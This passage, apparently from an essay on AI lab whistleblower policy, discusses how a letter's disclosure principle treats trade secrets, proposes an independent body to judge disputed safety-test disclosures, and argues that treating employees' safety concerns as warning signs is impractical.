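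The reply is mostly right but doesn't cover every case. The letter's last principle would protect staff who publish confidential information about risk after other processes have failed, and it doesn't repeat the exception for trade secrets, which Saunders counts as one kind of confidential information. Suppose an employee can show that a safety test was a sham only by revealing how the model was trained. The company and the employee could reasonably disagree about whether this was a leak of trade secrets or a warning. An independent body with the right to see both the test and the training method could settle the dispute without publishing either.

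Treating worry about safety as a warning sign is also impractical, because the worry is not confined to a small group. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." A company that treated such concern as a warning sign would have to investigate its own leaders first. It would also teach junior staff to hide their doubts, which would leave managers unable to answer them.
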